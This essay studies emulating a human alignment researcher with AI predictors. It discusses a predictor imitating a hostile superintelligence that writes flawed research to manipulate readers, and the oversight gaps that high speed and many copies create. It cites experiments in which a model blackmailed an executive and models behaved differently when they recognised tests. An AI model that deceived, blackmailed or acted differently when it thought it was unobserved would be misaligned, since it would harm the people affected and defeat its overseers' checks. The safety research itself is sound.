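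The danger grows with the quality of the work requested. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. A predictor can reason about research in the same way. In the standard formula for updating on evidence,

odds of an AI author = prior odds × P(text | AI author) / P(text | human author)

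Suppose the model starts with a 1 percent probability that an AI system wrote the next page in Alice's notebook. If the page is routine and equally likely from either author, the probability stays at 1 percent. If it contains a breakthrough that an AI author would produce once in 100 attempts and a human once in 100,000, the probability rises to 91 percent. From then on the model is mostly predicting an AI system, and Alice's record is not evidence of how that system would behave.

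Hubinger and colleagues worry most that the predicted author will be a hostile superintelligence that publishes flawed alignment research to manipulate its readers. The predictor can imitate such an AI if it can infer that one could exist and predict reasonably well what it would write, even if the predictor isn't superintelligent and saw no such AI in training. They compare the predictor to a human researcher doing his best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would, and say it would be unwise to follow his advice.

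Current models can often identify who wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked models to judge separately who wrote a document's prose and who came up with its ideas. On a sample of 860 documents, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 94 percent accuracy for prose and 97 percent for ideas. It also named the reviewer for 55 percent of about 15,000 anonymous conference reviews that had never been public. Models did better when they had probably seen more of a person's writing, so a researcher who has published as much as Alice would be easier to recognise than a beginner.

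*Represented but misread* (2026) found much weaker results with somewhat older models. It tested four models on messages written by two of them, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and none labelled more than 16 percent of the messages as AI-written. The training that turns a model into a helpful assistant made it worse at this, even though the model still represented the relevant information internally. Authorship may therefore still affect how a model continues a text, even if the model fails to name the author when asked. Neither experiment tested whether a request for better research makes a model write as an AI.

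### Remedies and their limits

Adam Jermyn's *Conditioning Generative Models* (2022) proposed two ways to get trustworthy research from a predictor. One is to set a trap for the imagined author. The prompt describes a world in which a superhuman AI can gain a great deal by openly harming humans, so a hostile AI should reveal itself by doing so. Jermyn conceded that a patient deceiver might wait for a rare signal or defect only subtly, steering culture towards its own ends over a very long time. It might also suspect that the opportunity is too good to be true.

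The other way, "Patient Research", describes a world with no powerful AI. Humanity bans research on machine-learning capabilities in the year 2000, treats chips with more than 10,000 transistors as controlled substances, and spends 2 percent of its income on alignment. In the year 4000, researchers finish a textbook that solves the problem, and others check its proofs for a century. The user asks for the textbook's contents, ideally in several versions from slightly different histories so the user can compare them.

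A commenter objected that when a described future is very unlikely to follow from the present, other explanations for it become more plausible. The most likely might be that a deceptive AI seized power and staged the history to get its work copied into our world. Jermyn asked why that would be more likely than humans having done something odd. Another commenter doubted that a realistic model would simulate such a history.

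Hubinger and colleagues make the objection more precise. Let m be the probability the predictor assigns to a hostile superintelligence already existing, and q the probability that the described events happen without one. If such an AI could fake any evidence and knew what the user would ask for, the odds that it is responsible for the events are roughly m to q. If m is 1 in 10,000 and q is 1 in a million, those odds are 100 to 1. Milder conditions, such as a disaster at chip factories or even a nuclear war that some alignment researchers survive, make new AI systems less likely, but they cannot push the risk below m, because m is the probability that a hostile AI already exists.

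Training only on old text would lower m, since a predictor with no data from after a certain year has less evidence pointing to a superintelligence. Several groups have built models of this kind for historical research. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. Models with such cutoffs assigned lower probability to events after them, whereas an ordinary modern model did not. One of the largest, Talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English published before 1930, according to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026).

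These models show that the cutoff works, but they can't write as Alice, whose field did not exist in 1930. A cutoff shortly before AI text became common would suit her better. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes a series of twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, but each is only as large as the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Hubinger and colleagues expected a cutoff to reduce capability, because much of what makes a predictor capable comes from recent text.

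Telling a modern model to write as if it were 1995 would be easier, but the model still knows what happened later and may treat the request as fiction or as evidence of tampering. *Time Machine Experiments* notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), which compared 3,800 AI-generated chapters with published novels, also found that simply asking for an earlier period failed. Dates also seem to matter little when strong models judge authorship. When Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, three leading models each changed at most four verdicts on prose or on ideas, no more than when the same prompt was run again.

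A developer could instead keep recent text and remove whatever AI systems wrote, in the hope that the predictor learns that AI systems exist but that their words never appear in its data. Hubinger and colleagues warn that even a little leftover AI text would undermine this lesson, and that a hostile AI could get humans to write what it wants. Detection has improved a great deal since then. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged about 1 human text in 10,000 and caught 97 percent of fully AI-generated texts, which would still leave 30,000 of every million AI texts in the data. Even the best models missed about a fifth of the texts in which an AI had written up or polished a human's ideas.

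If some of the predicted authors will be AI systems anyway, the user can try to make them well-behaved ones, for example by describing a world in which every major laboratory uses a safe method. The user would need some idea of which method is safe, and Hubinger and colleagues ask why anyone who knew that wouldn't use it directly. They see the approach mainly as a backstop. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested a related approach that changes the training data. Removing discussion of AI made models misbehave less, and adding synthetic examples of AI systems behaving well, about 1 percent of the training text, reduced misbehavior far more. For Alice's emulation, this would make a wrong attribution less harmful but no less likely.

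Splitting a large problem into small ones keeps each request ordinary. Jermyn suggested in a later post that the user ask for the next five years of posts on an alignment forum, and run several such requests in parallel, each with different research priorities. But the user can't safely feed one run's results into the next, because five years of research that appears overnight looks like the work of an AI. Risk also accumulates across runs. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of predicting a deceptive AI, the chance that at least one of 1,000 runs does so is 63 percent. The total risk grows more slowly if the runs tend to fail together.

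Two further suggestions would help less than they seem to. A user could accept only machine-checkable proofs, but we don't know how to state most of the research the user wants in that form, and a clever author could exploit any flaws in the checker. The user could instead ask the predictor how to condition it safely. Humans are more likely to answer this question than to solve alignment outright, so a human author is more plausible, but the user still has to trust the answer. The predicted humans might also say they don't know.

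Asking for less is the remedy closest to Alice's filter. Hubinger and colleagues suggest trying increasingly unlikely conditions and stopping once the quality of the work stops improving, because going further adds risk without benefit. For Alice, the conditions might range from a typical week's notes to her best month with excellent collaborators. They should stop well short of a notebook in which she solves her whole field in an afternoon.

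### What a strict filter excludes

Hubinger and colleagues put the upper limit of their approach at what a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, perhaps five years. They say that the approach stops working above that level, and hope that the first AI systems to transform the world will fall below it and help to align their successors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* similarly ranks a method that only fits a dataset among those with the lowest risk of adversarial failure, but says that the method "maxes out at around human performance".

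A filter based on Alice's record sets a much lower limit than that, because one person does only a small part of what any group of people could do in ten years. It would also stop her emulation from developing as a living researcher does. In her eleventh year, the real Alice would probably take up a method that didn't exist in her tenth. A reviewer who applies the record test strictly would not let her emulation use that method, so it would keep working with outdated tools. The life test relies on weaker evidence, but it would allow the new method because learning one is a normal part of a scientist's life.

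The filter restricts some kinds of alignment research more than others. It allows replications, code review and studies of small networks, but mostly excludes direct contact with stronger models and decisions about their release. Whether the permitted work could ever be enough to align superhuman systems is disputed. The developer must also find another way to do the excluded work. If human researchers do it, it proceeds at human speed, and the laboratory may fall behind competitors that have no such filter. If an ordinary AI agent does it, the least familiar tasks go to a system with no human original.

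## Speed, long working lives and many copies

Even if Alice's emulation does only familiar tasks, it can end up in a situation she never faced if it works fast enough, for long enough or in enough copies. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 days of her ordinary work. At her own pace, one emulation would take 2.7 years and a thousand copies would take a day. One emulation running 1,000 times faster would also take a day, but it would go through 2.7 years of subjective time. "Time compression" can refer to all of these, although speed, length of work and number of copies put the emulation in quite different situations.

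### A world that answers slowly

An emulation cannot directly sense its own speed, because speed is not one of its inputs. A brain emulation, for example, passes through the same states in the same order on fast hardware as on slow. If Alice's emulation spends a week of its own time on a proof without outside contact, its chance of finding the proof is the same at any speed. It can notice its speed only when it interacts with something that runs at the ordinary pace, such as a clock, a colleague or a long computation.

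At a speed-up of 1,000, a one-second delay in opening a file lasts almost 17 minutes for the emulation, and a colleague who answers within ten minutes seems to take a week. An eight-hour training run, which Alice would leave going overnight, lasts eleven months. Delays like these make her best habits harder to keep. Alice asks a colleague before she does anything she can't undo, and she might wait ten minutes for an answer. The emulation would wait a week every time, and Alice's record doesn't show whether she would keep asking if she had to wait that long.

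The developer can remove the delay by pausing the emulation until the answer arrives. The pause takes no subjective time, so the emulation won't notice it unless a timestamp or a clock gives it away. But pauses use up the speed. If a share f of a project's calendar time goes on waiting for the outside world, and the emulation does the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

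1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

If an emulation runs 1,000 times as fast as its original (s = 1,000), a project finishes about twice as fast when half of its original duration was spent waiting, about ten times as fast when a tenth was, and about 91 times as fast when a hundredth was. The gains are therefore largest for proofs, reading and writing, and much smaller for experiments. A developer who wants larger gains has a reason to replace the slow parts of the world with fast ones, for instance by having the emulation talk to other emulations instead of people.

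### How much the original can review

High speed weakens human oversight even when the emulation can't notice the speed. At a speed-up of 1,000, one calendar day holds 24,000 subjective hours. If the emulation works through all of them, and the living Alice spends eight hours a day reviewing its work at the pace the emulation experienced it, she sees one hour in 3,000. If it works only eight hours in every 24, she sees one working hour in 1,000. Skimming ten times faster would raise that to one in 100, but with a hundred such copies it would fall to one in 10,000.

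Random checks this sparse catch only frequent faults. If Alice picks her eight hours at random from the 24,000, the emulation has to misbehave in about 2,000 of them, or one in twelve, for her to have an even chance of seeing any misbehaviour that day. A program that flags suspicious hours for her could do much better if it can detect that kind of fault.

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Wei Dai raised a related problem. Cohen had described a version of his scheme in which the real humans sometimes step in to choose an action and the learner updates on their choice. Dai pointed out that if the imitation runs much faster than the humans, they can't see all the inputs it has received.

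Suppose the emulation has spent a subjective month studying a textbook, and Alice then steps in to make one decision. She hasn't read the book, so her decision doesn't draw on it. The learner now has evidence that Alice, after a month of studying a textbook, acts as though she had never read it. The models of her that best fit this evidence are ones that forget the book or never absorbed it. Her corrections would therefore lead the emulation to ignore most of what it has encountered at work, and they would come from the narrow set of cases she had time to review.

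In reply, Cohen took back his suggestion that the imitations could learn new skills from textbooks. He thought they could still do the other tasks he had in mind, such as monitoring computers and writing code, even if the humans had time to review only the last hundred or so actions. In his basic set-up an action is one keystroke, so a hundred actions make little more than a line of text. The actions would have to be much larger for this review to be useful. Cohen also noted that a developer could finish training and then freeze the policy. That removes the pressure to forget, but the emulation then can't learn from Alice's later corrections.

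### How small errors build on one another

The developer can hide an emulation's speed from it, but hiding the length of its working life would mean erasing part of its history or memory. A long history also gives small errors time to accumulate, because the emulation later reads much of what it writes.

Suppose that one evening the emulation writes a notebook entry describing a result slightly more confidently than Alice would have. When it reads the entry the next morning, the notebook is slightly less like hers, which makes another overconfident entry slightly more likely. Each change is small, but after a thousand entries the emulation may be working from a notebook that Alice would never have written, and her own record is then poor evidence of how she would continue it.

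Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the number of errors an imitator makes over a whole run. Suppose the imitator's error rate per action is ε in the situations that the demonstrator (here Alice) gets into, and a run has T actions. The expected number of errors over the run is then at most T²ε. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda review this result and later work in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022).

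As long as the imitator stays in situations Alice gets into, it errs at a rate of ε per action, so the chance that it makes a first mistake during a run of T actions is at most Tε. After that mistake it may be somewhere she has never been, and it could get every remaining action wrong, making at most T mistakes in total. The expected number of mistakes in a run is therefore at most T²ε.

The ceiling drops to the order of Tε under two conditions. The training has to cover situations that the imitator's own mistakes lead to, and show what the demonstrator would do there. The environment also has to be approximately recoverable, which means that someone who acts as the demonstrator would can get back on course after a mistake at limited cost. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the difference is large:

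| Actions in a run | Ceiling on errors, T²ε | Ceiling with recovery, Tε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |

In the last row, the worst-case ceiling allows an error in every action, so it no longer guarantees anything. An emulation that makes 500 decisions a day reaches that point in 20 subjective days, or less than half an hour of real time at a speed-up of 1,000.

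Many mistakes in Alice's work can be corrected. A failed test exposes a bug, and rerunning an experiment exposes a fluke. A leaked file or a colleague's lost trust is much harder to put right. Her record includes recoveries from her own mistakes, but an imitator may make other kinds.

Ross and colleagues did without the recoverability condition in 2011 by using a learner whose average error shrinks as it sees more examples. But their method takes a lot of human time, because the number of choices it needs from the demonstrator grows with T². A run ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many choices.

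All of this work assumes that the environment restarts after each run. Cohen and colleagues compare a driving agent that gets a new car whenever it crashes with one that has only one car. Their other example is a sales representative, who can't restart a relationship with a client. Their method avoids the assumption by having the imitator hand uncertain decisions back to the human, who may be running a thousand times slower than the imitator.

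### Decades without an ordinary life

Even a perfect copy would face the effects that decades of nothing but work can have on a person. At 1,000 times human speed, a forty-year career takes about two weeks, and three hundred years of work take about 110 days.

A brain emulation would presumably need something like sleep and company, since the brain it copies does. It is less clear whether a policy learned from behaviour would need them. The people in Cohen's house take turns at the computer, so the log contains only their time on duty. He expected the imitations to feel well rested at work even if nothing simulates their leisure, which seems right for a single shift. But if the history contains forty hours of typing without a break, an accurate model of Alice will predict the typing of a very tired Alice, or of someone else who has taken over the keyboard. The developer would have to divide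 the work into believable days, and after some years the history would still lack the holidays, illnesses and family news of a normal working life.

There is little human evidence on long isolation, and the best-observed cases are short. In the Mars-500 experiment, six men lived in a sealed mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011, with messages delayed to mimic the distance from Earth. Mathias Basner and colleagues, who monitored the crew, reported in 2014 that two of the men showed no distress or disturbed behaviour, while one reported symptoms of depression in most weeks. Two of the six accounted for 85 percent of the conflicts the crew reported. Conflicts with mission control were about five times as common as conflicts within the crew.

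The volunteers in the 520-day Mars-500 isolation study were screened, had company and knew when it would end. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 520 days in about half a calendar day. Longer human cases are harsher and less informative. Albert Woodfox spent more than forty years in solitary confinement in Louisiana and wrote a memoir about it, but a prisoner fighting for release is a poor model for a researcher at work.

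The life test can therefore support a stay of a year or two with some company, but it gives very weak support for decades. The crew members also differed so much from one another that results for people in general would be a poor guide to how Alice would respond. If she had once spent a winter at a polar research station, a developer would want to know how it went.

### A person thinking in a box

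Some proposals would have a person think for much longer than any of this. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, used one to give a powerful AI a goal without anyone having to write down what people value. The definition goes roughly like this:

1. Record data on a person's brain, and define a model of the person as the simplest one that fits the data.
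2. Connect the model, on paper, to an idealised computer with no limits on time or memory.
3. Let the modelled person think for as long as they like, using the computer for whatever they want, and finally output a number.
4. Tell the AI to make that number as high as possible.

The person could, for example, use the computer to simulate the AI and base the number on how well the AI behaves. Nobody has to run any of this, because the AI only has to reason about what the person would output, much as a mathematician can reason about a calculation too long to carry out. As far as Christiano knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

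The person in this definition is an emulation facing all the pressures of time compression at once. Their working life has no limit, they never have to wait for the computer, and any companions they have are ones they created.

In *formalizing value extrapolation*, an online discussion of the proposal, several people doubted that the person would cope. One commenter imagined kidnapping someone and telling them to spend the rest of their life in a box, working out whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. The prisoner might grow resentful, become mentally ill after ten years, or give the wrong answer out of spite, and a simulated prisoner would feel exactly the same. Entertainment could distract them from the question or change their values. If the simulation would end once they had an answer, they might think mainly about their approaching death.

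Christiano replied that this left out the unlimited computer, which the person would use early on to build an extremely pleasant place to work. They could also create a community from copies of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth. He conceded that their values might change in other ways. For instance, they would soon work out that their situation was hypothetical, which might change their view of how much hypothetical people matter.

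The critic still objected that early choices about the surroundings could have large and unpredictable effects on later ones. The critic also thought that someone with complete control of their world would be tempted to put the question off forever, and that this might start innocently, with an attractive simulated companion. Another commenter thought that creating a society of emulations, keeping it productive and preventing everyone's values from drifting was far too hard for one person. A third objected that no moral person would be willing to create the suffering in the simulated Earths.

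Christiano's answer deals fairly well with loneliness and boredom by giving the person powers that no human has ever had, so it replaces one unprecedented situation with another. He later said in *What is paul-boxing?* that the box had never really been necessary. He thought the more important idea was to find out what a person would do in a favourable environment.

He and Dai then disagreed about how favourable it has to be. Jessica Taylor, another alignment researcher, had suggested a test case with living people. An AI puts a group of them in a secure box with food and housing, gains as much power as it can while keeping the box intact, and asks them after 100 years what it should do next. They can settle some questions then and leave the rest for another century.

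Dai thought that 10,000 of the smartest, sanest and most philosophically able people on Earth might give a reasonable answer, depending on how well they could pass these qualities on, since none of the original group would still be alive. Christiano thought that even one person with a day to think would be good enough, because they only had to make some progress towards becoming smarter while keeping their values. He thought a larger group with more time would do better.

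Dai answered that people who make progress on easy problems may still get stuck on hard ones, and that they would have to leave an enormous amount of power unused until they knew how to use it safely. Dai asked what fraction of them would vote to go back into the box for another hundred years. Christiano thought many people would be happy to, if the box could grow into something like a small city and later a small country. He thought they were about as likely to get stuck inside the box as anywhere else that people deliberate.

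The two also disagreed about outside interference. Dai expected hostile AI systems to try to get manipulative messages into the box, and they would need to succeed only once. Christiano thought that an AI able to protect its own hardware could also protect the box, and could simply pass no messages into it.

Dai held that without easy checks, such as controlled experiments or proofs, people's ideas tend to diverge, as they do in politics and religion. On that view, it is much less risky for Alice's emulation to work alone for a long time on replications than on what an AI system ought to value.

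Taylor's box is also closer to ordinary life than a long-lived emulation would be. People in the box live for a normal human span and have children, who grow up and argue with their elders. An emulation of Alice that works for a century is a single mind with a hundred years of memories. Small communities have often lasted that long, but no human mind has had such a long working life.

### Colleagues who are all Alice

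With many copies, a developer can get a lot of work done without giving any emulation a long life. Splitting work into shorter runs also limits compounding errors. At an error rate of 1 in a million, the worst-case ceiling is 100 errors for 10,000 actions in one continuous run, but only one error in total if the same actions are split into 100 separate runs of 100.

A copy can't tell that a thousand others exist unless it meets one or finds traces of one, such as a file edited in exactly its own style. Even if the copies never interact, the developer has to consider their combined behavior. If Alice would do something once in a million decisions, a single emulation of her that makes 500 decisions a day would do it about once every five and a half years, and a thousand such copies would together do it about once every two days.

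Working together puts the copies in an unfamiliar situation, because Alice's habits of checking rely on colleagues who differ from her. Suppose she overlooks one bug in ten, and so does a colleague who reviews her code. If their oversights are independent, one bug in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer is a copy that overlooks exactly the bugs she does, one in ten still gets through. Real copies would fall in between, since they would have read different things that morning and a learned policy involves some chance. Agreement among ten copies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten different researchers, and Alice has no experience of discounting it.

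Cohen imagined the imitations in a flexible hierarchy, with some managing others and deciding how to divide up the computing time. He didn't expect them to revolt, arguing that if the tasks are ones humans can do and everyone is fairly happy, an imitation would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everybody's self-interest. This is less reassuring for a staff of copies than for a staff of varied people, where a plotter has to win over colleagues who have their own reasons to refuse. If one copy found a convincing reason to rebel, the same reason would probably convince the rest.

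A team of emulations of different people would avoid some of this. In Cohen's scheme, the developer can train one policy on the logs of many households, labelling each household's inputs, and then choose whom to imitate by attaching that household's label to the next input. A developer with records of Alice's whole research group could use the same method to emulate her colleagues too. The emulated colleagues would run at the same speed as her emulation and disagree with it in roughly the ways her real colleagues disagree with her. However, each emulation's imitation errors would become inputs to all the others.

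### Restarting the same day

Some research takes years and can't be split into separate mornings of work. One suggestion is to have the emulated researcher wake up repeatedly on the same day, with a written record of everything done so far but no memory of doing it. The starting date moves forward only as fast as the real calendar.

The emulation never gets older than the living Alice, and its day stays close to one she could have now, so the developer can give her the same notes from time to time and compare her next step with the emulation's. With a fixed date, a language model that predicts her also doesn't have to account for a distant future in which AI systems may have written her notes.

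But people don't normally wake up to a thick file of their own work that they can't remember writing. The file also grows. If each day's notes take five minutes to read, after 96 days reading them all takes a full eight-hour day. The emulation would have to start summarising, and if a summary left out an earlier Alice's doubts about a result, later Alices wouldn't know she had them.

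## Familiar surroundings and what the emulation knows about itself

Alice works at a desk near a window, and people ask about her weekend. An emulation given only her tasks would have none of this, although her whole record comes from a life that included it. A developer could try to simulate the rest, and would then have to decide what to tell the emulation about where it is.

### A safe place to think

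In 2018 Wei Dai proposed something similar for a different purpose. Dai feared that AI systems might corrupt people's values, and that an AI that learned its goals from living people would then learn the corrupted ones. Dai suggested that the AI instead take its goals from an idealised human, such as a brain emulation in a familiar, safe and supportive virtual environment, with other people for company and nobody able to manipulate it from outside. The AI wouldn't have to run this emulation at first, but would estimate what the idealised human would conclude, using living people as evidence. Dai thought it should start doing so as early as possible, without waiting for living people to contradict one another, since they might all be corrupted in the same direction.

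"Idealised" is a slightly misleading word, because the proposal improves only the environment. As one commenter pointed out, these are ordinary people who behave better because their environment is safe. Outside it they would be as vulnerable as anyone else, and if the emulation is only a rough prediction of a person, it may make worse decisions than the person would. A pleasant virtual office would spare an accurate copy of Alice some strain, but it wouldn't correct the errors in an inaccurate copy.

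Rohin Shah, who wrote an alignment research newsletter, objected that he would often trust people who are in a situation over people who reason about it from a safe distance. He gave the example of the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had thought waterboarding an acceptable interrogation technique, agreed to undergo it, and quickly changed his mind. Hitchens must have known beforehand that it was very unpleasant, but he still learned something by going through it. Shah also argued that distribution shift is a reason to doubt the judgement of someone who lives in a sheltered environment, because the circumstances of real people are unfamiliar to them.

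Dai replied that idealised humans are free to seek out such experiences, even waterboarding, once they know how to do so safely. Unlike the rest of us, they don't have to deal with strange inputs before they are ready. Paul Christiano made much the same point and added that an idealised human could choose experiences without the limits that technology and competition impose on real people. Shah then withdrew the objection but said one difficulty remained, since an idealised human might decline to be waterboarded even though the experience matters for deciding what to do on behalf of people outside.

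The reply works less well for an emulated researcher, because it assumes plenty of time. Suppose engineers ask Alice's emulation what to do about a model that is copying itself out of the laboratory. The emulation can't spend a year working up to the experience. It can answer from its quiet office, having never seen such an incident, or the developer can put it in the middle of one before it is ready. Somebody must also judge when it is ready. If the emulation judges this itself, each step may look small to it, but many small steps could take it far from anything in Alice's record.

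### A real week with a different question

Somebody would have to build Dai's virtual environment. Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, proposed using a real stretch of a person's life instead. The proposal's full name, according to Orthogonal's *the QACI alignment plan table of contents*, is the question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI. It goes roughly like this:

1. A computer stores a file that serves as a question. A person spends some time with it, perhaps a week, and stores another file as the answer.
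2. Later, an AI considers the world as it was when the computer stored the question, but with that file's bits replaced by a different question of the same length.
3. The AI estimates how that altered world would have continued, and what answer the person would have stored at the end.

Leake and Persson express this mathematically in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The difficulty is specifying which file, in which universe, the AI should replace. They consider pairs of programs in which the first splits a world state into the file and everything else, called τ, and the second rebuilds a world from τ and any file of the right length. The definition gives more weight to simple, fast pairs and to altered worlds that share most of their past with the original. An attacker might create a second copy of the question file elsewhere to mislead the search, so the definition is meant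 to pick out the matching state closest in time.

The answer file must begin with a signature computed from the answer and the question together, which stops the search from picking up an answer to a different question. The signature alone is 2³¹ bits long, or about 268 megabytes. Nobody could calculate all of this exactly, so the AI would make its best guesses, as it would about the person in Christiano's box.

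Everything in τ stays familiar. The person has their own body and memories, their friends answer the phone, and the weather is what it would have been anyway. No one has to simulate an office or make up messages from colleagues. The person also spends no longer on the question than the real interval allowed.

The question changes, and so do its consequences. Leake and Persson's first question is a short request for a good way to score an AI's possible actions, padded with zeros to the length of the original file. The AI evaluates the answer as mathematics, which can itself call up more intervals with new questions. *A rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* would even let the person choose the decision theory, the rule by which the AI should choose between actions. Orthogonal accepts that all this gives power to whoever is in the interval. If that person wanted as many diamonds as possible,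 the AI would pursue diamonds. No human has ever had this responsibility, even though the room the person sits in is completely ordinary.

They may also realise at once which version of the week they are in. A long, unique file could contain random data. If the real file did, anyone who opens it and finds a readable question knows that they are in the altered week, and that this week may exist only as part of a calculation. This needn't shock them, since they helped to set up the scheme.

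A developer could borrow the idea by starting Alice's emulation from a recorded Monday morning and changing one email. Once the emulation replies, someone has to invent her colleagues' side of the conversation, because the record contains only their responses to the reply Alice actually sent. The recorded week may be of little use by Wednesday.

### Managers who may guess what they are

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Dai asked Michael Cohen whether his imitations would think of themselves as imitations or as real people. Cohen said that this depends on what the imitation observes, provided it is accurate. As long as its observations resemble those of the real people, any conscious being inside it will believe it is a real person. If it observes things that would make the real people suspect they were software, it will suspect this too.

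Dai then asked what would happen if the training data contained no conversations about childhood and someone asked the imitation about its own. It would presumably make something up. Dai asked whether it would remember the same story later, and whether it might panic, as a human might, if it realised the story was invented. Cohen agreed that even a good imitation's childhood memories would in a sense be false, because it never had the childhood. He expected that developers could include enough conversation in the training tasks, and that training would weed out models that predicted people badly. His reply addresses how convincing the memories are, but not what happens when one stops being convincing.

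Dai found a similar problem with the imitation's surroundings. In Cohen's scheme, the learner keeps many possible models of the humans and samples from them when it acts. One model might have good weather outside the house and another bad, so an imitation asked twice about the weather could give two different answers. Cohen suggested sampling a whole run of actions together, which keeps the surroundings consistent until a real human next chooses an action. After that, the weather may change again. An emulation as suspicious as Alice might well notice such changes when it rereads its log.

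The hardest case was management, since Cohen's list of possible tasks included supervising other imitations. Dai asked whether the managers would know that their staff were imitations. If they thought their staff were real people, the developer would have to keep up that pretence too. If they knew the truth, they would probably suspect that they were imitations themselves. Dai thought this was so far from the training data that Cohen must be assuming both that the learner copes with extreme distribution shift and that the original people would not panic or do something unsafe in that position.

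Cohen answered with his test of whether the real humans would do the same if someone called them in. The test is useful, but it works oddly for this question. If someone calls in the living Alice, she knows that she came to work by bus that morning, which her emulation did not do. Shown a log full of signs that the person at the keyboard is software, she will conclude that the log belongs to her emulation and calmly carry on. A policy trained on her choices might still learn to carry on calmly, as the developer would want, but a brain emulation isn't trained on her choices and would draw its own conclusions from the log. To predict them, the developer needs to know what Alice would do if she had good reason to believe she was software, and she has no such reason while she is alive and in her own body. She can imagine having one, and the developer can record what she says and does, but that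 is weaker evidence than the test seems to provide.

A learned policy also raises the question of what the predicting system knows, as distinct from what the person it predicts knows. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky that a good predictor may contain a part that decides what to think about, and that this part may see that gaining control over humanity would improve its predictions. They reply that this part's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computer before a prediction was finished, so the simplest model of its own actions covers only the computation. It has to know a lot about Earth to predict people, but it need not regard its choices as affecting anything there.

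That reply is most convincing for a system trained only to predict behaviour. Developers usually also train today's chatbots to describe themselves as AI systems and to act on the world through software tools. An emulation built on such a chatbot starts with much more information about what it is, even if its instructions say that it is Alice.

### How long a staged office would convince

Developers test language models in invented situations, which provides some evidence on how well the models recognize them. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. The models were asked how likely each was to come from a test. Given one of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83 percent of the time, compared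 with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Both humans and models did better on records of AI agents doing tasks than on chats, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to simulate a researcher's working day.

Needham and colleagues asked the models this question directly. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from 2025, reports how often the model raised it unprompted. An automated auditor ran the model through a wide range of made-up scenarios, and in about 13 percent of the transcripts the model said it might be in a test. It may have suspected this in others without saying so. In early 2026 Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without much more work.

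A model's behaviour can also depend on what it believes about its setting. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Claude Opus 4 handled email at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers told it to consider first whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of the runs where it said it was in a test. These statements may not reflect what the model believed, and the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Still, the gap is large enough that if an emulation realised its office was staged, its good behaviour there would be poor evidence of how it would behave in a situation it believed was real.

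These tests were also short, whereas an emulation might spend months in its office. Suppose it starts by assigning a one in a million chance to its surroundings being staged, and each day it notices one clue that is twice as likely in a staged office as in a real one. If the clues are independent, the odds are about even after 20 days and roughly 1,000 to 1 in favour of staging after 30. In practice, many clues would have a common cause, so suspicion should grow more slowly, but some clues would be much stronger. Simulated colleagues are an obvious weak point, given how accurately the best models in the experiments by Desai and colleagues recognised AI-written prose.

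One in a million is also far too low if Alice agreed to the project, because her emulation may remember agreeing. If it knows that the developer planned a thousand copies, all with the same memories up to that day, it has good reason to think it is probably one of them. Vladimir Slepnev, another participant in the 2018 discussion, raised a similar problem for Dai's idealised human, who might conclude that they were most likely in a simulation. If the developer made a brain emulation by preserving and slicing Alice's brain after her death, the emulation might also remember her last illness. The developer could remove these memories or avoid asking her permission, but both are hard to defend.

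It might be possible to suppress the suspicion. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to write Python code with type hints (optional labels for data) when it believed it was being tested. They could then make it write as if it were in ordinary use by altering its internal activity, even when there was a clear sign of testing. Doing this to Alice's emulation would be risky because it could also make her less suspicious of results that look too good. Both suspicions probably draw on the same habits of mind, and her suspicion of such results is a large part of why anyone would want to copy her.

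On this evidence, a staged office might plausibly convince an emulation for a shift of a few hours, especially if its work involved little contact with anyone, but it would be unwise to count on the illusion lasting for months. Alice is especially hard to fool this way because her field includes research on how AI systems recognise tests.

### The objection to deceiving it

Even a perfectly convincing office would be open to a moral objection. Nobody knows whether an emulation of Alice would have experiences, and Cohen described himself as pretty uncertain about anything to do with consciousness. Anders Sandberg, in *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014), suggested that we should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as its original, and treat it accordingly. Shutting Alice in a false office with false friends to get work out of her would clearly wrong her. If her emulation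 has a mind like hers, it is hard to see why doing the same to it would be acceptable.

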